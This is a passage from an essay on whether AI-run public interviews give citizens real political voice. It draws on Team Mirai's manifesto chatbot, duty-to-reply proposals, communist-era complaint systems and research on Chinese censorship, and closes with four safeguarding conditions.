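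The fear Gordon describes is also a reason not to require councils to reply. If a council had to respond to every set of interviews, a nervous one might hold fewer of them, or ask only about uncontroversial topics such as parks. Residents might then be worse off than if the council had asked freely and promised nothing.

Consultations can also change policy when the government does not have to respond. In 2023 China's internet regulator published strict draft rules for generative AI and invited comments. Experts expected few changes, but 64 days after the comment period closed, the regulator issued a much looser version that exempted research and systems not offered to the public. People could send comments by email, by letter or, for some documents, through a government portal, but had no formal way to discuss them with the regulator. *Public Consultation and Policy Change in China's Cyber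 Governance* (Brussee, 2026) compares drafts of the regulator's rules with the final versions and finds that officials' own priorities and the complexity of the bureaucracy affected the changes more than society did. For the generative AI rules, the comments helped reveal an existing conflict within the government between security and economic development.

Advice can be enough when someone in government already wants to hear it. A duty to reply would matter most for people whose complaint has no supporters there.

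### Who got into the manifesto

Team Mirai accepted very few of the suggestions that came through the chatbot Idobata for its 2025 manifesto, but it accepted most of the others. Both rates in the table are estimates based on the total of about 9,700 suggestions, 98% of which came through the chatbot.

| | Through the chatbot | By other routes |
|---|---|---|
| **Suggestions** | About 9,506 | About 194 |
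| **Accepted** | 190 | 158 |
| **Acceptance rate** | 2% | 81% |
| **Range if 98% is a rounded figure** | 2% | 65% to 100% |

Rounding hardly affects the chatbot's rate, but it does affect the other route's, because any share between 97.5% and 98.5% rounds to 98%, and half a percentage point of 9,700 is about 49 suggestions. "Roughly 80%" is the best estimate, but it could be well off. The gap between the routes is very large either way.

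The two kinds of suggestion may have been very different, so the party did not necessarily listen to programmers and ignore everyone else. Some of the 87 changes that Anno accepted in 2024, before the chatbot existed, were technical updates rather than new policies, and a party can accept a corrected date without a debate. Some of the people who used other routes may also have been close to the party.

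Duplicate suggestions could matter even more. If fifty people asked the chatbot for cheaper childcare and the party accepted one of their suggestions, the acceptance rate would be 2%, even though all fifty got what they wanted. The chatbot also brought in more accepted changes than all the other routes combined, so it gave more people a chance to influence the manifesto.

The acceptance rate doesn't measure whether a party has met a duty to reply. A party that rejected every suggestion but gave good reasons would answer more people than one that accepted 2% and said nothing about the rest. Schneier and Sanders don't report how many of the roughly 9,350 unsuccessful suggestions received an explanation.

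Explaining 9,350 refusals at ten minutes each would take one person about 39 forty-hour weeks. Software could group similar suggestions so that the party had to answer each group only once. But it could also write a polite refusal to every suggestion in an afternoon, which would satisfy the wording of a duty to reply but defeat its purpose.

AI interviews make replying harder still. A party can accept or reject a particular change suggested for its manifesto. But in October 2025 someone told Team Mirai's interviewer that the Diet had to prove it could reform itself, and it isn't obvious what would count as an answer to that argument. Whoever commissioned the interviews would probably have to reply to the main points in the summary, so the quality of the reply would depend on the quality of the summary.

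Team Mirai's decision on the sales tax is an example of a reasoned refusal. Before the February 2026 election, the major parties promised to cut the tax. According to *Japan’s Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It*, Team Mirai reviewed dozens of suggestions from the public and decided to keep the tax unchanged, while offering families a child tax credit and lower social insurance contributions. Anno explained that people would get less relief from high prices in the short term but essential programs would keep their funding.

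Anyone who had asked for a tax cut could read this reason and disagree with it. The effect of the suggestions is less clear. Schneier and Sanders write that the party "maintained" its position, so the party presumably held that position before the review, and they don't say how many people wanted a cut. The suggestions may have led to the help for families or changed nothing. A published count, with the party's answer to each main argument, would settle this.

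Voters did get to judge the platform in an election soon afterwards, and nearly four million of them supported the party. A ministry that consults people between elections faces no such vote. Still, nobody could vote on the sales tax separately from the rest of the platform.

### Feeling heard and getting an answer

People can feel heard without an answer from anyone in power. For example, Yasmin Green told Albergotti that the share of people who felt heard rose from 40% to 68% with We the People. Jigsaw also reports that nearly 80% of participants felt they understood other people's views better.

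With about 2,400 participants, a rise from 40% to 68% means that roughly 670 more people felt heard. Some people who didn't feel heard may have left early, but that can hardly explain the whole rise. Dropouts alone would produce it only if 41 of every 100 participants had quit and none of them had felt heard.

But comparing answers before and after can't show that the conversation itself caused the rise. Participants may have guessed what the organizers hoped to hear the second time. An hour of friendly discussion about gardening might have had the same effect, but there was no comparison group to test this. It is also unknown whether people still felt heard a month later, when the topic was no longer in the news.

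Even a lasting effect would concern fellow citizens, not officials. A city could test whether an answer adds anything by interviewing all participants and sending a random half a written reply from the council. A month later, it would ask both groups whether they felt heard by the council and whether they could name anything it had done about their concerns. If people felt equally heard without a reply, the council could have their goodwill without answering them, and residents would have good reason not to rely on goodwill.

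Since 2015, Brazil's Senate has invited citizens to submit questions for its committee hearings. According to Noveck, it received 46,000 questions in 2023 and 69,000 in 2024, and senators responded to about 90%. That is more than a hundred responses per hearing, so many must have been brief or covered several questions at once. The committee chair is also free to choose which questions to use. Senators don't have to answer, but the habit of doing so seems strong. The head of the office in charge says committee chairs ask where the list of questions is when it is late.

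### What communist governments learned from complaints

Governments that voters can't remove have also worked hard to learn what people want. Their history partly supports a duty to reply and partly casts doubt on it.

In *Dictatorship and Information* (2023), the political scientist Martin Dimitrov compares Bulgaria and China under communism. He argues that such governments can easily collect information about people against their will, but only some persuade people to volunteer it. They need this volunteered information to deal with discontent before it becomes public.

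Dimitrov explained the difference in an interview with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2023). People who suspect someone is watching them may pretend to support the government. People who complain want an apartment, a job or their unpaid wages, so they have no reason to hide their dissatisfaction. The secret police also collected jokes, and in one Bulgarian case dreams, but officials didn't know what to do with them, because a person who tells a joke about the leader may just like jokes.

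Dimitrov goes too far when he says that people who complain don't lie. Someone who wants a bigger apartment may well exaggerate how small their current one is, as the job seekers in Lakhiwal's study exaggerated to an AI. But a complaint shows what the person wants, and people have a reason to complain only if they expect something to happen.

This expectation mattered to the governments too. Dimitrov found that people protested less when they complained more. Complaints fell as the Eastern European governments approached their collapse, and officials understood that people were losing trust in them. He concludes that to survive, a communist government has to respond to complaints and protect complainants from retaliation.

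AI interviews resemble complaints in that respondents speak voluntarily, but they also resemble surveillance, because the government starts the conversation and may want the information more than respondents want to give it. If respondents never get anything in return, they may stop answering or say only what is safe. A government that wants honest answers therefore has a self-interested reason to respond.

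But replying didn't turn these complaints into political voice, because the communist governments decided which subjects people could raise. People could complain about housing and pensions, but strictly political complaints brought repercussions. A duty to reply improves answers only on the subjects people are allowed to raise. A city government could similarly send prompt, helpful replies about potholes and never discuss why it had canceled an election.

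Good information didn't save these governments either. Bulgaria's leaders knew in the 1980s how unpopular they were, but the economy was weakening and people had lost much of their fear, so the leaders could not offer enough concessions or impose enough repression to survive. In the book review *Martin K. Dimitrov. Dictatorship and Information*, Matovski (2024) writes that the officials who overthrew the Bulgarian leader Todor Zhivkov found the courage to do so only after reading security reports, unseen by ordinary Bulgarians, about growing discontent.

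An experiment in China suggests that pressure makes local officials more responsive. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) submitted a request for help with a welfare benefit to 2,103 county government websites, in a study that Wu has since replicated from the original data. Some versions of the request hinted at collective action if the government didn't help, some threatened to report the government to its superiors, and some stressed the writer's loyalty to the Communist Party. Both threats made the governments considerably more responsive than a plain request did, while loyalty made no significant difference. Someone who explains her problem to an AI interviewer, however well, is making a plain request, without the pressure that Hirschman included in his idea of voice.

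### Criticism without a crowd

A government may welcome criticism from individuals and still fear what they could do together. The best-known evidence comes from King, Pan and Roberts (2013), *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*. They collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors could remove them, and kept checking which had disappeared. They then identified the event behind each of 87 sudden bursts of discussion.

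In the cases King and colleagues examined most closely, censors removed about 80% of posts about events that could bring people together, such as a protest or the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei. They did so whether a post attacked the government or defended it. They removed only about 10% of posts on subjects like food prices and the one-child policy, again regardless of opinion. A blogger's post calling a city government shameless and inhuman stayed online. But censors removed a large share of posts about a false rumor that salt protects against radiation, apparently because the rumor had sent crowds to the shops.

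King and colleagues describe the Chinese people as "individually free but collectively in chains". They add that as long as the government prevents collective action, social media can be an excellent way for it to learn what people think of its policies.

Private AI interviews could serve this purpose even better. Social media censors have to remove posts after people have written them, and sometimes after others have read them. In an AI interview, respondents never see each other's words. A government could let a million people criticize it as harshly as they liked, and learn what made them angry, without having to delete anything.

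Later research has qualified the finding about censorship. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, point out that many of the posts coincided with campaigns when the government was asking for criticism of its proposals. Censors may therefore have been tolerating criticism that officials had invited, which is a much smaller freedom. This correction makes the study more relevant to AI interviews, where the government invites everything people say. Gallagher and Miller (2021), in *Who not what*, used leaked documents from a social media company to study which users and posts it reported to the government. Who was posting often mattered more than what they wrote, because the party wanted to limit the reach of influential people outside its control. AI interviews don't create that problem because they don't give anyone a following.

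King and colleagues also couldn't observe what people were too frightened to write. And censors left up many posts about protests. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2017), in *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*, identified over 2.5 million posts in their protest category alone, though samples suggest that about half or more of such posts weren't about a particular event. They think the government left sensitive posts up because it could use them. Most of the large protests and strikes they studied could be predicted a day in advance from posts. In May 2013 officials in Chengdu noticed a call for a Saturday demonstration against a chemical plant, so they turned the weekend into working days and made students come to school. A few hundred people demonstrated, compared with more than 10,000 at a similar protest in Kunming the same day.

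But leaving such posts up is risky for governments because it can help protests spread. In *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024) studied how protests spread between cities as the microblogging site Weibo grew rapidly. To separate Weibo's influence from other connections between cities, they compared this spread with that in the years before the site existed. After a protest in one city, Weibo raised the chance of a protest elsewhere within two days by about a third of its average level. They estimate that by 2013 the largest wave of protests would have affected cities with nearly 15% of China's population, compared with 6% without Weibo.

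Censors removed posts that told people where and when to meet, so few remained. Protests still spread through posts about what had caused them and how angry people were. Qin and colleagues conclude that an authoritarian government has to choose between learning more from its people and containing collective action.

Private interviews might spare the government this choice. A good AI interviewer asks about the causes and the anger, and respondents would be telling only the government. No one has tested this, and people who have just complained to an AI may then complain to their neighbors. In a country with a free press and a right to protest, interviews wouldn't stop people from organizing, but they wouldn't help them organize either. Officials who feel well informed may also see less reason to meet people who have organized, as Ginsberg found with polls and unions.

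Publishing the transcripts would let residents discover that others have the same problem. A tenant could find forty complaints about her landlord, but not the names of the people who made them. The interviewer could therefore end by asking whether she would like to hear from others who raised the same issue. A governor shouldn't keep the list of people who say yes, because it would identify angry tenants who want to meet, which is information the officials in Chengdu would have wanted.

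### Four conditions

Together, these arguments suggest four conditions that would bring a set of AI interviews closer to citizen voice. Each condition would prevent a particular failure, but a reluctant government could find a way around each one.

| Condition | What it would prevent | How a governor could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| **Published transcripts** | Hiding an unwelcome finding | Interview people only about harmless subjects |
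| **A duty to reply** | Ignoring a finding | Send stock answers |
| **A right for citizens to add questions** | Keeping a subject out of the interviews | Require more signatures than people can collect |
| **An independent host** | Slanting the questions or summary, or identifying critics | Choose a friendly host or cut its budget |

Team Mirai already publishes its transcripts, which raises privacy problems on more sensitive subjects. A duty to reply needs a limit to be practical. Suppose a council interviews 10,000 people, lets each of them mark one point as the most important, and must answer every point marked by at least 1% of them. At most 100 points could reach that threshold, and in practice far fewer would. The council could write those answers in a few weeks. Problems that affect only a few people would need another route, because a resident who can't get her wheelchair into the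 library shouldn't need 99 others to mark the same problem before the council replies.

The right to add questions would help most in the hypothetical town where interviews about buses missed the problem of rent. But the details matter, as Madrid discovered. If the town had 100,000 residents and required signatures from 1%, the 600 people who mentioned rent would fall short even if they all signed. A threshold of 300 would let them add a question, but it would also let any club with 300 members add one, so the council might allow the five proposals with the most signatures each time.

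An independent host can protect respondents and promise them confidentiality and a fair summary, but only the government can promise a response. Jigsaw and the Napolitan Institute didn't govern the people who took part in We the People, so those people had little to fear from them. For the same reason, no official had to respond to the report. For respondents to be promised both protection and a response, the host and the government would have to agree before the interviews on a date by which the government must reply.

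In Dorchester, a Boston neighborhood with little trust in the city government, local organizations are building their own chatbot, called "On the Porch". Gordon describes it as a source of local information, not as an interviewer. But organizations like these could also host interviews, and they would still be there after the city had lost interest.

### Whoever grants a right can withdraw it

All four conditions normally depend on the consent of those they are supposed to restrain. Anno chose to publish his party's interviews and could stop. Noveck assures members of Congress that committees would "retain full discretion" over which of the public's questions to use, if any. Her proposal might have had no chance without that assurance, but it would also leave a committee free to drop the practice as soon as the questions became uncomfortable.

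Governments have neglected or dropped such projects before. Noveck notes that Singapore started a program of citizen discussions in 2019 and abandoned it after a handful of sessions with about fifty people each. Anno's team visited Taiwan and found that use of the government's participation platform, Join, had declined. The platform had lost its engineering support, and Audrey Tang, its best-known champion, had left the government. Anno concluded that such tools should run automatically and not depend on a charismatic leader. Automation protects a tool from neglect, but ministers can still ignore the results.

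A law would be harder to withdraw than a promise, but it would have to require more than a request for comments. Since 2018 China's central government has required public comment on virtually all major new regulations. Brussee finds that the internet regulator now asks for comments on almost every new document but has no regular way of discussing them with the people who sent them. A useful law would set a deadline for a reasoned reply and let residents go to a court or an ombudsman if none came.

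Defenders of the conditions can answer that this objection would apply to voting too, since a parliament can change election laws, yet few people conclude that voting is worthless. But a government that tried to cancel an election would face opposition from parties, newspapers and crowds. Interviews have no such protection unless the respondents know about each other. If a council stopped answering the tenants' association, its members would find out at their next meeting. Ten thousand people who had each talked to a chatbot at home might each suppose that only their own reply was late.
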